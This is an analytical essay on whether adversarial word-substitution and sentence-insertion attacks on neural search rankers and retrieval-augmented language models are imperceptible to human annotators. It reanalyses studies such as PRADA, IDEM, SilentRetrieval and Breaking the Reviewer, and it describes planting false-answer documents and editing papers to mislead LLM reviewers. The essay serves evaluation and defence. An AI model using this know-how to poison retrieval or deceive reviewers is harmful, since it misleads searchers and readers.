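# Judging whether adversarially perturbed web documents still look natural

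## What it means to call a perturbed document imperceptible

Search engines usually find and order web pages in two steps. A fast first stage picks a small set of candidates, often a hundred or a thousand, from a collection of millions. A slower second stage sorts them into the list the searcher sees. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain this split as a balance between efficiency and quality in *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, a survey of how robust such systems are to attack. For the second stage, many systems now use a neural ranker, a neural network that scores how relevant each document is to the query and orders documents by that score. The ranker is often a cross-encoder, which takes the query and the document together as one input.

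A high search ranking brings visitors, and some site owners have always tried to get one without earning it. The older method, term spamming, stuffs a page with words that people search for, and search engines became good at catching it. Neural rankers are vulnerable to subtler edits, because their scores can shift a good deal when someone changes a few words in ways that make little difference to a human reader. A word-substitution attack exploits this by replacing some words of a document with near-synonyms, chosen so that the ranker places the document higher for a given query. The edited text is called the perturbed document, and the unedited text is the original document. A fair test of whether the perturbed document looks natural needs the original as a control.

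Papers on these attacks nearly always describe the change as imperceptible, meaning that some observer, a person or a program, cannot tell the perturbed document from an unedited one. The strength of that claim depends on the observer and on what the observer is shown.

### The formal requirement

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PRADA*, introduced the word-substitution attack on neural rankers and gave it a formal definition. Take a query q, a document d and an edited version d′. The edit is a valid attack when

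Rank(q, d′) < Rank(q, d), subject to Sim(d, d′) ≥ ε.

Rank is the position in the list, so a smaller number is better, and moving up one place is enough. Sim is a similarity score that a program computes from the two texts, and ε is the minimum score the attacker must maintain.

Only the second half of the formula represents imperceptibility, and it doesn't fully capture the idea. Wu and colleagues write that the perturbed document should escape human judges, read as grammatical and stay consistent in meaning with the original, but the formula covers only the last of these requirements. A similarity score measures how close two texts are, not whether the perturbed one, read alone, looks like something a person would write. Small edits also meet the similarity condition easily. *One Word is Enough* (2026) presents attacks that perturb a document with a single word and reports similarity to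 the original above 97%.

Other formulations loosen or replace the condition. Liu and colleagues' survey defines the attacker's goal as maximising the gain in rank plus similarity multiplied by a weight λ. This sets no minimum similarity, so a large enough gain in rank can offset a loss of similarity. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a later paper on defence by the PRADA group, uses a different bound. The attacker may change at most a share δ of the words, each to an entry in a fixed list of synonyms. This limit is simple to check, but the definition adds only that "ideally" every such document means the same to human judges. The analysis mainly takes δ = 1, which lets the attacker replace every word on the page, and I doubt anyone would expect a page rewritten that way to pass for the original.

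### Why text differs from images

This use of "imperceptible" comes from image recognition, where the word had a firmer meaning. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added a faint pattern to a photograph and changed the label an image classifier gave it. They capped the change to any one pixel at 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The cap is a crude measure of what people see. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) points out that it treats a change to one corner pixel as the same size as a change across the whole picture. But if the cap is low enough, a person can compare the two pictures side by side and see no difference.

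A change to text cannot be made gradually smaller, because a word is either the same word or a different one. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) states that in language "all changes are perceptible". In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues start from the same observation and ask what an adversarial example in text could then be.

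Anyone with both versions of a document can find every substitution with a file-comparison program, so a perturbation can only be imperceptible to an observer who sees one version. A searcher who clicks on a result sees only one, but a search engine may have kept a copy of the page from an earlier visit. The formal definitions above do not cover that case.

To test whether people notice an edit, an experimenter has to show them one version, mixed in with originals, but testing whether the meaning survived requires showing them both the original and the edited text. Morris and colleagues recommend pairs for questions about meaning and about newly introduced grammar errors. They warn against simply asking how "similar" two texts are, since people may call two sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if those words reverse the meaning.

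### Five claims under one word

Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026), in *Led to Mislead*, describe the text that an attacker inserts as imperceptible to human readers and to automated detection systems, and a few lines later they ask that it preserve the document's fluency and quality. Much of the field writes this way. The survey by Liu and colleagues puts spam detectors, grammar checkers, human judgement and perplexity (a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model) under the one heading of "naturalness". *SentAttack* (2026) uses the same heading for a fluency rating by a language model, a perplexity score and a count of grammatical errors. At least five separate claims are in play:

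- Readers do not notice the edit.
- The text is fluent.
- The meaning is unchanged.
- The document's relevance to the query is unchanged.
- Automatic filters do not flag the document.

A text can be fluent and still look tampered with. Morris and colleagues give the example of Shakespeare's sonnet with its first words changed to "Am I gonna compare thee". The line is grammatical and keeps its meaning, but it mixes two periods of English, so a reader may well suspect that someone altered it. A text with errors can also pass as unaltered, because suspicion depends on what people expect from a given kind of text, and they expect less from a web page than from a sonnet. In an example from the PRADA paper, the attack edits a question-and-answer page about the government of Japan, changing "constitutional monarchy" to "constitution monarchy" and "it awards the vote" to "he awards the vote". Both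 changes introduce plain errors, but the page already runs questions, answers and site slogans together without capital letters, so a reader could attribute them to carelessness.

Meaning and relevance are harder to separate. Research on text classifiers makes a similar distinction. *How do humans perceive adversarial text* (2023) separates validity, whether people give the edited text the same label as the original, from naturalness, which covers suspicion, grammar and whether the text makes sense. Validity is weak evidence of naturalness. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) notes that a person's correct classification of an edited text does not show how perceptible the edit is.

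A ranked document has no such label, and the counterpart is its relevance to the query. An attack has to leave relevance unchanged, because if an edit makes a page more useful to the person who typed the query, the page deserves its higher rank and the ranker has made no mistake. Relevance can stay the same when meaning changes, as when a page about a treaty is edited to give the wrong year but is still about the treaty. It can also change when the original meaning is intact, as when an added sentence answers the query.

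The claim about filters is somewhat different, because a filter may flag a document for something no reader minds, such as the number of words it shares with a query, and may miss an error that any reader would notice.

### The edits and the texts

Four edits come up again and again in the experiments:

- Query-term repetition overwrites a run of words in the document with the words of the query, repeated (a variant puts the query itself at the start).
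- PRADA replaces the words that most influence the ranker with synonyms.
- PAT, from Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Order-Disorder*, puts a few extra words at the start of a passage.
- IDEM, from Chen, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models*, inserts one generated sentence that links the query to the document.

Some of these methods are designed to pass a test that researchers later apply to them. The PAT search penalises word sequences to which a language model assigns low probability, because a filter could easily remove nonsense with high perplexity. A low perplexity score for PAT therefore partly reflects this penalty, and is weaker evidence that a reader would notice nothing.

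Most of the experiments use MS MARCO, a public collection of web documents, passages and search queries. Its documents average about 1,129 words and its passages about 58, so an edit of a given size is much easier to notice in a passage. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, the IDEM sentence can be up to 12 words long, about a fifth of an average passage. The PRADA paper reports changes to 7.8% of the words in passages, or four to five words per passage, and to 4.0% of the words in documents.

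The document figure is probably a percentage of about 385 words, not of all 1,129, because a baseline in the same comparison replaces 50 words per document and is listed at 13.0%. BERT, the language model behind the rankers in that paper, can process roughly that much text at once. If the base is 385 words, PRADA changes about 15 of them, and a person who reads the full page sees those changes scattered among more than a thousand words.

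### An illustrative passage

The following passage is invented, and no ranker has scored it. It has 40 words, and the imagined query is "how long does cooked rice last in the fridge". The original reads:

Cooked rice keeps for four days in the refrigerator if you cool it quickly and store it in a sealed container. Rice left on the counter overnight can cause illness, because some bacteria survive cooking and grow at room temperature.

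The perturbed version has three substitutions, in italics, or 7.5% of the words:

Cooked rice lasts five days in the refrigerator if you cool it quickly and store it in a sealed container. Rice left on the counter overnight can cause illness because some bacteria survive cooking and grow at room temperature.

Replacing "keeps" with "lasts" is the kind of change attackers call imperceptible. The new sentence reads well, means the same, and brings the passage closer to the wording of the query.

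Replacing "grow" with "grows" preserves the meaning but breaks the grammar. A grammar checker should catch the error. A reader might notice it, or might dismiss it as a typo.

Replacing "four" with "five" is the awkward case. The sentence is fluent, nothing in it would make a reader suspicious, and a filter has no obvious reason to flag it, but the passage now gives a different answer to the question. Someone grading relevance might well give both versions the same grade, since both are about how long cooked rice keeps. "Four" and "five" aren't synonyms, but neither are "he" and "it", which PRADA swapped. Such methods choose replacements by the distance between word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words, and words with nearby vectors don't always mean the same thing.

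### Thresholds, false positives and AUROC

Most automatic tests return a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which a score counts as suspicious. If high scores are suspicious, the test flags every document above the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more perturbed documents but also flags more unperturbed ones. When Wu and colleagues ran a spam detector on PRADA documents at seven thresholds, it flagged a larger share at each lower threshold.

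The false-positive rate is the share of original documents that a test wrongly flags. A detection rate means little without it, because a program that flags every document detects every perturbed one. Likewise, if annotators call a third of the perturbed documents suspicious, the meaning of that result depends on what share of the original documents they also call suspicious.

Researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare tests without settling on one threshold. The curve plots the share of perturbed documents caught against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen perturbed document gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen original, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means the test separates the two groups completely, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

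A detector with a good AUROC can still be impractical as a filter. Suppose one web page in a thousand is perturbed, and a filter catches 90% of those pages at a false-positive rate of 5%. Out of 100,000 pages, it flags 90 of the 100 perturbed ones and 4,995 unperturbed ones, so fewer than one flag in fifty is correct.

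## Tests with human annotators in papers on ranking attacks

The formula in the PRADA paper doesn't use human judgements, but Wu and colleagues also showed their perturbed documents to human readers, and later papers copied much of the design. They drew 40 queries at random from the MS MARCO document collection and took nine documents for each, for a total of 360 originals. They made two edited copies of every original, one with PRADA and one with query-term repetition, then shuffled all 1,080 texts and gave them to three labellers.

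The labellers scored the grammar of each text from 1 to 5 and marked the text as attacked (0) or not attacked (1). The average of those marks is the paper's measure of imperceptibility, so a value of 0.88 means 88% of the marks were "not attacked". The labellers also compared each edited text with its original, giving 2 if the meaning was completely consistent, 1 if the text was partly relevant and a person could still understand the original information, and 0 if it was no longer relevant.

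| Texts | Grammar (1 to 5) | Kappa | Judged unattacked | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 3.50 | 0.373 | 0.88 | 0.475 |
| PRADA | 3.23 | 0.478 | 0.85 | 0.486 |
| Query-term repetition | 1.69 | 0.177 | 0.06 | 0.647 |

Kappa measures how much labellers agree beyond what chance would produce. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Wu and colleagues describe values above 0.4 as moderate agreement.

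When labellers judged whether a text had been attacked, PRADA came within three percentage points of the originals. They caught repetition 94% of the time, which shows that they were looking at the texts but little about whether they could catch anything subtler, because the repetition runs for about 50 consecutive words. In the paper's example, the page about the government of Japan breaks off into "does do government does do government" for several lines. A third of the texts looked like this, and labellers who had just seen one may well have let "constitution monarchy" pass.

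The amount of reading probably mattered too. A labeller who read all 1,080 texts in full would have read about 1.2 million words, which takes about 80 hours at 250 words a minute. If the labellers saw only the first 385 words or so of each text, the reading would still have taken 28 hours. Wu and colleagues do not report how long the work took. A person who skims will notice fifty repeated words but miss fifteen scattered synonyms, so hurried labelling would have favoured PRADA.

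The attack did less well when labellers compared its documents with the originals. PRADA averaged 1.37 out of 2 for meaning, with a kappa of 0.412. That average means that between 31% and 63% of the scores fell short of "completely consistent", depending on how many were 0 and how many were 1. Labellers who saw both versions often found that the meaning had changed, although those who saw only one mostly noticed nothing. The scale is also a little muddled, since its top grade concerns meaning and its lower grades concern relevance.

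### How firm the three-point gap is

The paper reports no uncertainty for the gap between 0.88 and 0.85, but a rough interval is easy to compute. If p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of independent judgements behind them, the standard error of the difference is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ),

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side.

The sample size n is difficult to choose. Each group has 360 documents and 1,080 labels, but the three labels on a document are not independent, because labellers tend to agree. A common correction divides the number of labels by 1 + (m − 1)κ, where m is the number of labels per document and κ, the kappa, stands in for the correlation between two labels on the same document. This leaves about 554 independent judgements for the originals and 548 for PRADA, which gives the 3-point gap an interval from −1 to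 7. Counting each document once would widen the interval to −2 to 8, and treating every label as independent would narrow it to 0 to 6.

The calculation assumes that the documents are a random sample and that the two groups are independent, and neither assumption quite holds. Both groups contain the same pages, which would usually make the interval narrower, and nine pages share each query, which could make it wider. More seriously, the interval accounts for the choice of documents but not for the choice of annotators. Wu and colleagues give no information about the three people who judged the documents, and three others might have judged them differently.

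### IDEM's retest of PRADA

Chen and colleagues included PRADA among the rival methods when they tested IDEM, their attack that inserts one generated sentence. They mixed 32 perturbed passages from each method with 32 originals and split the set into two halves. Two annotators judged each half, marking every passage as attacked (0) or normal (1).

| Passages | Judged normal | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
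| IDEM, choosing among up to 100 sentences | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| Originals | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| IDEM, choosing among up to 500 sentences | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| PAT | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Brittle-BERT | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| PRADA | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Query placed at the start | 0.36 | 0.55 |

(Brittle-BERT is an attack from 2022 that puts a few tokens at the start of a text and, unlike PAT, makes no attempt to keep them fluent.)

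PRADA's score fell from 0.85 in its own paper to 0.45 in the retest, and the gap to the originals grew from 3 points to 24. With 64 labels per group and the same correction for agreement, the interval around the 24-point gap runs from about 4 to 44 points. The retest supports the claim that these annotators could tell PRADA passages from originals, but gives very little information about how well they could do so.

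The two experiments differ in several ways, each of which would widen the gap. Chen and colleagues used passages, where PRADA changes about one word in 13, compared with perhaps one in 75 in a full document. Wu and colleagues had said that word replacement becomes less reasonable in very short texts, but they ran their human test only on documents.

The IDEM paper includes a 51-word example passage about carrying a baby in a sling. PRADA changes at least four of its words: "carry" becomes "wear", "or" becomes "ord", "warmth" becomes "warm", and "bond" becomes "bondage", so that eye contact with the baby "can help you bondage". A careful reader would be unlikely to miss that in a passage that takes fifteen seconds to read.

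The annotators also differed. For IDEM, Chen and colleagues recruited graduate students in computer science who knew enough to understand how ranking attacks work. The PRADA labellers knew that attacks existed, because the question told them, but they may not have known what an attack on a ranker looks like. Such knowledge makes people more suspicious of everything, and the students did mark 31% of the originals as attacked, against 12% in the PRADA test. The larger share of perturbed texts in the IDEM test, six in seven against two in three for PRADA, may also have made the students more suspicious.

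Annotators can flag more texts as suspicious without getting better at telling originals from perturbed texts. Averaging the accuracy on originals and the accuracy on perturbed texts accounts for this. In PRADA's own test, the average is (0.88 + 0.15)/2, or 51.5%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. In the retest it is (0.69 + 0.55)/2, or 62%. The students were therefore both more suspicious and somewhat more accurate, though 62% is still a poor score for people who know what they are looking for.

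The Brittle-BERT result is a reason to trust these annotators less. Half the labels on Brittle-BERT passages were "normal", although in the paper's example the attack opens the passage with a string that begins "pendingerabidheartedivating aged aged". The annotators called passages that opened with the query itself, a grammatical question, normal only 36% of the time. One explanation is that people who know about ranking attacks look for query words and dismiss gibberish as the junk text that web pages often contain. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues report whether the annotators could see the query, which would greatly affect how well they could look for its words.

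### A third panel

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested PRADA again in *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models*. Their paper shares five authors with the PRADA paper and uses the same human evaluation criteria. It studies a harder kind of attack, in which one edit has to raise a document's ranking for a group of about 20 queries on the same topic, such as "shoes for running" and "hiking shoe". Three annotators judged 50 randomly sampled perturbed documents per method, along with the originals. They scored each document's fluency from 1 to 5 and marked whether they thought it had been attacked.

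This panel judged 0.89 of the original documents unattacked, with a kappa of 0.53, almost exactly matching the PRADA labellers. But it judged only 0.62 of the PRADA documents unattacked, with a kappa of 0.42.

| Test | Texts shown | Edited texts per method | Originals judged unattacked | PRADA judged unattacked | Gap in points, with rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | documents | 360 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 3 (−1 to 7) |
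| Chen and colleagues | passages | 32 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 24 (4 to 44) |
| Liu and colleagues | documents | 50 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 27 (14 to 40) |

The intervals for the first and third tests don't overlap, so chance in the choice of documents is unlikely to explain the difference. Passage length can't fully explain it either, since Liu and colleagues used documents. Theirs were shorter, averaging 408 words, and PRADA could replace up to 50 words in each. They also had to adapt PRADA by averaging each word's importance over all the queries in the group, so the substitutions differed from those the original method would have made for a single query. These differences may account for the result, or the three people may have been more attentive. Nobody seems to have shown the same perturbed documents to two panels, which would settle the question.

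The fluency scores are another reason not to compare numbers between panels. Both sets of original documents came from MS MARCO, but Liu and colleagues' annotators gave theirs 4.68 out of 5 and the PRADA labellers gave theirs 3.50. PRADA's score of 3.56 in the later test is higher than the originals' score in the earlier one.

In the same experiment, Liu and colleagues tested two attacks of their own, one that replaces words and one that puts a five-word phrase at the start of the document. They trained each attack with and without a penalty for unnatural text, and the same panel of annotators judged the results. The annotators judged 0.75 of the word-replacement documents unattacked with the penalty and 0.34 without it. For the added phrase, the figures were 0.82 and 0.14. The penalty weakened the attacks only a little, at least against this ranker. Without it, the share of documents that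 rose for every query in the group went from 40.1% to 45.1% with word replacement and from 48.6% to 55.8% with the added phrase. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that every method with such a constraint, including their own, lags behind the original documents in naturalness.

This panel also reacted strongly to query words. When the five words at the start were random terms from the queries, the annotators caught 95% of the documents. When PAT chose the five words, they caught only 27%, although its phrase in the paper's example is garbled. PAT adds "inclusiveb resortrao taxi all" to a resort hotel's page, which opens with site navigation ("Skip to main content", "Sign in"), where a stray phrase stands out less than it would in the middle of a paragraph.

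PRADA did best in the paper that introduced it and much worse in the two papers that used it as a baseline. This could happen without cheating, because authors tune their own method to their own data and run rival methods with default settings. Tests by people who were not proposing an attack are therefore better evidence of how visible it is.

### Kappa, and a disguise that looked better than the original

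Chen and colleagues' strangest result is for their own method, IDEM. The annotators judged 78% of the IDEM passages normal, nine percentage points more than the originals, but their kappa on those passages was 0.11, close to chance. Chen and colleagues call the low kappa reasonable, because annotators would find it hard to agree on texts whose manipulation is hard to see. The way kappa works does not support treating disagreement as a sign of a good disguise.

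For two annotators the formula is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of texts on which they gave the same label and pₑ is the share on which they would have matched by chance, given how often each uses each label. With three or more labellers, Fleiss' version of kappa, which Wu and colleagues used, averages the agreement over all pairs and computes chance agreement from the pooled labels.

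For the same raw agreement, kappa is much lower when the labels are lopsided. Suppose two annotators agree on 85% of texts. If each calls half the texts normal, they would match by chance 50% of the time, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.70. If each calls 90% of the texts normal, they would match by chance 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, and kappa drops to 0.17. The labels on query-term repetition in the PRADA test were lopsided in this way, and their kappa of 0.647 corresponds to raw agreement of about 96%.

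The IDEM sample is small enough to reconstruct label counts that fit the reported scores. If we assume for simplicity that one pair of annotators labelled all 32 passages, a score of 0.78 means that 50 of the 64 labels were "normal". A kappa of 0.11 then fits 20 passages that both annotators called normal, 2 that both called attacked, and 10 on which they split. For the originals, a score of 0.69 and a kappa of 0.44 fit 18 passages that both called normal, 6 that both called attacked, and 8 splits. The annotators therefore agreed on 22 of the IDEM passages and 24 of the originals. This difference of two passages, together with more frequent "normal" labels, lowers kappa from "moderate" to almost zero.

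The low kappa also does not show that the disguise worked. Annotators agreed moderately well about which originals looked attacked, presumably because some web text really is odd. If the perturbed passages were perfectly disguised, annotators would judge them the same way and should agree about equally well, with a kappa near 0.44 rather than 0.11. Low agreement can also arise because annotators use different standards or have stopped paying attention. Two annotators who answered at random would produce a kappa near zero even if the edits were very clumsy.

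The score of 0.78 doesn't show that IDEM passages look better than originals either, because the nine-point difference has an interval from about −8 to 26. A version of the same attack that chose among up to 500 sentences scored 0.64, five points below the originals, with a kappa of 0.54. Most likely, both versions are near the originals, but 32 passages are too few to show how near.

### SilentRetrieval and a p-value of 0.064

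A more recent experiment, in *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026), used more annotators and reported a significance test. The paper studies attacks on systems that fetch documents and pass them to a language model, which writes an answer from them. The attacker plants a document that the system will fetch and that contains a false answer. The method starts from a real passage of about 100 tokens, changes some tokens while keeping the text fluent, and adds a generated sentence that states the false answer. This changes the text more than swapping in a few synonyms, so the experiment is more informative about human testing than about word substitution.

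Ten annotators with research experience in language processing rated 600 documents in random order, 150 from each of four groups: unperturbed text, SilentRetrieval and two earlier attacks. They scored every document from 1 to 5 for fluency, coherence, apparent factual plausibility and suspiciousness. Qian combined the ratings for each document and counted it as flagged if its combined suspiciousness score was 4 or more.

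| Documents | Fluency | Suspiciousness | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 4.52 | 1.42 | 7.3% |
| SilentRetrieval | 4.03 | 1.94 | 14.7% |
| PoisonedRAG | 2.83 | 3.58 | 56.7% |
| Token-swapping attack by Zhong and colleagues | 1.87 | 4.24 | 83.3% |

The annotators agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure related to kappa that also suits graded ratings) of 0.74. The threshold of 4 is strict. If the combined rating is an average, a document that half the annotators find blatantly suspicious and the other half find harmless gets a 3 and falls below the threshold. That may be one reason the rate for unperturbed text, 7.3%, is lower than the 11% to 31% in the three ranking experiments.

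The annotators flagged SilentRetrieval documents twice as often as unperturbed ones (22 versus 11 out of 150). Qian compared the two rates with Fisher's exact test and got a p-value of about 0.064, above the usual limit of 0.05. Qian describes the difference as not statistically significant, but adds that a larger sample might reveal a gap and that the design does not prove the documents indistinguishable from benign ones.

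The caution is justified because whether the difference is significant depends on the choice of test. Fisher's test is conservative with counts this small. A chi-squared test without a continuity correction gives a p-value of about 0.04 on the same 22 and 11 documents, which most journals would call significant. The interval for the 7-point gap runs from about 0 to 14.

The suspiciousness ratings give clearer evidence of a difference than the flag rates. The averages differ by 0.52. The paper gives no standard deviations, but on a scale from 1 to 5, the variance of a set of ratings with mean μ cannot exceed (μ − 1)(5 − μ). With 150 documents in each group, the standard error of the difference is therefore at most 0.17, so the gap is at least three standard errors wide. If the documents were independent samples, annotators did find SilentRetrieval documents more suspicious on average. The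 flag rates show this less clearly because they reduce each five-point rating to a yes or no.

The same thing probably happened in the PRADA test, where the grammar scores differ (3.50 and 3.23) but the attacked-or-not marks show no clear gap. Assuming a standard deviation of one point, the 0.27 difference in grammar scores is more than three standard errors with 360 documents per group. At the widest possible spread, it would be just under two standard errors.

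Qian also ran a smaller experiment in which three volunteers who had edited Wikipedia read 150 attack passages formatted as Wikipedia paragraphs. They judged whether each would survive the check that editors make on new pages, and expected 78% of the SilentRetrieval passages to survive, against 34% for PoisonedRAG and 12% for the token-swapping attack. The test included no unperturbed passages, so there is no baseline for the 78%. If the volunteers would have passed 80% of genuine paragraphs, they could barely distinguish SilentRetrieval passages from real ones, whereas a pass rate of 99% would mean they caught about a fifth of the attack passages.

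### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no difference. A small p-value is evidence of a difference, but a large one means only that the data would not be very surprising, which is common with small samples. With 32 passages per group and originals judged normal 69% of the time, an attack that lowered the rate by 15 points would produce a significant result only about three times in ten.

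In Chen and colleagues' experiment, PAT scored 14 points below the originals, with an interval for the gap of about −7 to 35, so the difference is not significant. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, it scored 16 points below, with an interval of about 4 to 28, which is significant. The gaps are almost the same size, and the verdicts differ mostly because the first experiment had 64 labels per group and the second had 150. A non-significant result is therefore not proof that an attack is imperceptible, because asking fewer people about fewer documents makes a real difference harder to detect.

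An equivalence test checks whether a gap is small enough to ignore. Before seeing any data, the experimenter picks a margin, the largest gap that would still be too small to matter. The test then tries to reject the hypothesis that the true gap is at least as large as the margin. In the usual version, which uses two one-sided tests at the 5% level, the experimenter may claim equivalence only if the entire 90% confidence interval for the gap lies inside the margin. A one-sided version exists for cases like ranking attacks, where it doesn't matter if perturbed documents look less suspicious than the originals.

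PRADA's own result does fairly well by this standard. Its gap of 3 points has a 90% interval from about 0 to 6, so the test would support equivalence with a margin of 10 points but not 5. SilentRetrieval's interval runs from about 1 to 13 points, so its result would fail with a margin of 10. It would pass with a margin of 15, but annotators flagged only 7.3% of the unperturbed documents, so an attack could triple that rate and still count as invisible. The margin should depend on how often people suspect ordinary text and on how the result will be used. None of the four papers sets a margin.

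Showing equivalence also takes many judgements. If people suspect 12% of originals, as in the PRADA test, and the true gap is zero, a test needs about 720 independent judgements in each group for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 5 points. At the 31% rate in Chen and colleagues' test, it needs about 1,470. With a 10-point margin, these numbers fall to roughly 180 and 370. The PRADA test, with the equivalent of about 550 independent judgements per group, is large enough only for the wider margin, and the IDEM test, with a little over 40, is too small for either.

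Three of the four main tests used panels of two to four people, none of them described as ordinary searchers, and the fourth used ten researchers. More labels from the same few people would not be enough, because the judgements have to be independent and the conclusion is meant to hold for readers in general. Reader studies outside search have used larger panels.

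## Larger reader studies of word substitution

The largest of these studies is *How do humans perceive adversarial text*, by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy. They recruited 378 adults, 200 through the crowdsourcing site Prolific and the rest through LinkedIn, university networks and similar channels. The texts were film and business reviews of at most 50 words. Nine published attacks had edited many of them, replacing words until a program that labels reviews as positive or negative changed its output. The edits resemble those of a word-substitution attack on a ranker, but they aim to change a label instead of a position in a list.

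The questionnaire first defined a computer-altered text as one in which a program has replaced some words with others, without mentioning synonyms. Each participant then read ten reviews one at a time, five altered and five original, and never saw both versions of the same review. For each review, they answered questions about its sentiment, grammar and clarity, and chose between "written by a human" and "computer-altered". Those who chose "computer-altered" marked the words that looked changed. Next, participants read four more altered reviews, were told how many words had been replaced in each, and had to pick exactly that many. Finally, they saw those four beside their originals and judged whether the edits had added grammar errors and kept the meaning.

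### What 378 readers noticed

Readers judged 60.3% of the altered reviews and 21.4% of the originals to be computer-altered. With about 1,700 judgements of altered reviews, the 39-point gap has a margin of error of roughly three points if the judgements are independent. The average of the accuracies on altered and original texts was 69%, compared with 51.5% for PRADA's labellers and 62% for IDEM's. Across the nine attacks, the share of reviews judged altered ranged from 46.5% for the least visible to 68.5% for the most visible, so even the lowest rate was well above the rate for originals.

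Finding the replaced words was harder. Readers who thought a review was altered marked 45% of the words that the attack had replaced, and 52% when they knew how many to look for. Random picking would have found about 23%, judging by the number of reviews at each level of alteration.

Readers suspected 87% of the altered reviews whose meaning they rated "not clear", but only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear", not far above the rate for original reviews. Many of the altered reviews they caught had probably stopped making sense.

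Dyrmishi and colleagues may have reversed their result for grammar. They conclude that grammar errors did not make readers more suspicious, because readers suspected 44.6% of the altered reviews where the answer to the grammar question was "Yes" and 73.0% where it was "No". But the question printed in the paper is "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "Yes" should mean that the reader saw no errors. If the analysis counted "Yes" as a report of errors, readers were in fact more suspicious when they saw errors. That would also explain why readers seemed to report fewer errors as the attacks replaced more words, while an automatic grammar checker found more.

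The 60.3% figure probably overstates how often readers would catch passages altered by the ranking attack PRADA, which changes 7.8% of the words in a passage. Suspicion rose with the share of words replaced. Half of the judgements concerned reviews with more than a quarter of their words replaced, and only 13% concerned reviews with a tenth or less replaced.

### Substitutions written by people

These problems might come from clumsy algorithms, and people might choose better substitutes. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*. They had 43 crowdworkers edit 170 film reviews under the same restriction as the algorithms, swapping single words without adding or deleting any. The researchers asked them to preserve the meaning and grammar, and after each round of changes showed them how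 the classifier's prediction had moved.

Mozes and colleagues then ran four algorithms on the same 170 reviews. A separate group of 120 people rated how natural the texts were on a scale from 1 to 5, and another 120 rated the sentiment. Each text received between three and four ratings on average.

| Who chose the words | Edits that fooled the classifier | Of those, sentiment kept | Drop in naturalness |
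|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 0.50 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | −0.16 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 0.20 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 0.17 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 0.67 |

(The last column compares edited reviews with their originals and includes only edits that fooled the classifier and kept the sentiment. A negative drop means that raters found the edited reviews slightly more natural.)

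People were no better than the algorithms at keeping the text natural, and they changed the sentiment far more often. The standard deviations in the paper give rough 95% intervals for the drop in naturalness of 0.15 to 0.85 for human edits and 0.46 to 0.88 for TextFooler. The intervals for the other three algorithms include zero. The human figure is based on fewer than 50 reviews. Mozes and colleagues found few significant differences between the attacks, but with groups this small, that is weak evidence that the attacks are equally natural.

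Word substitution itself seems to be a tight constraint, whoever does the substituting. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a benchmark made of attack outputs, also suggests this. Five annotators checked each candidate text, which was kept only if at least four agreed on a label that matched the original's. The paper reports that this filtering removed about 86% of the outputs on a sentiment task.

The drops in naturalness are small, and the edits were light: each method replaced between 4% and 8.4% of the words on average, close to PRADA's rate in passages. The raters were also lenient. In one review, BAE changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the liest movies". "Liest" isn't a word, but the review still got 3.7 for naturalness, against 4.5 for the original. Film reviews on the web contain plenty of typos, and the version the raters saw had no capitals or apostrophes, so one more error was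 easy to overlook. The raters were also judging naturalness, and a reader can find a text natural enough without considering whether a program edited it.

### Readers who knew what to look for

In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that edit research papers to mislead language models reviewing them, and asked 31 master's and PhD students to spot the edits. In the first stage, a student saw a clean paper and an edited one, and had to say which was edited or answer "can't distinguish". In the second, the student saw a single edited paper, knew which kind of attack had produced it, and had to find the paragraph it had changed.

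Lin and colleagues' percentages leave out the people who declined to choose. The counts below reproduce all of those percentages if 29 people responded for each attack.

| Attack | Type of edit | Chose the edited paper | Found the paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| PuncAttack | punctuation inside words | 15 of 17 | 18 of 26 |
| DeepWordBug | misspellings | 8 of 13 | 24 of 25 |
| StyleAdv | sentences in biblical style | 16 of 22 | 4 of 19 |
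| TextFooler | near-synonyms | 10 of 16 | 7 of 27 |
| BERT-Attack | words a language model proposes for the context | 4 of 8 | 2 of 26 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that meaning-preserving substitutions are hard to notice even for readers who know that an attack has taken place. The second stage supports this well, since only 2 of 26 students found the paragraph that BERT-Attack had changed. The first stage provides weaker evidence because four right answers out of eight are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 16% to 84%. Its more informative result is that 21 people said they couldn't distinguish the papers at all.

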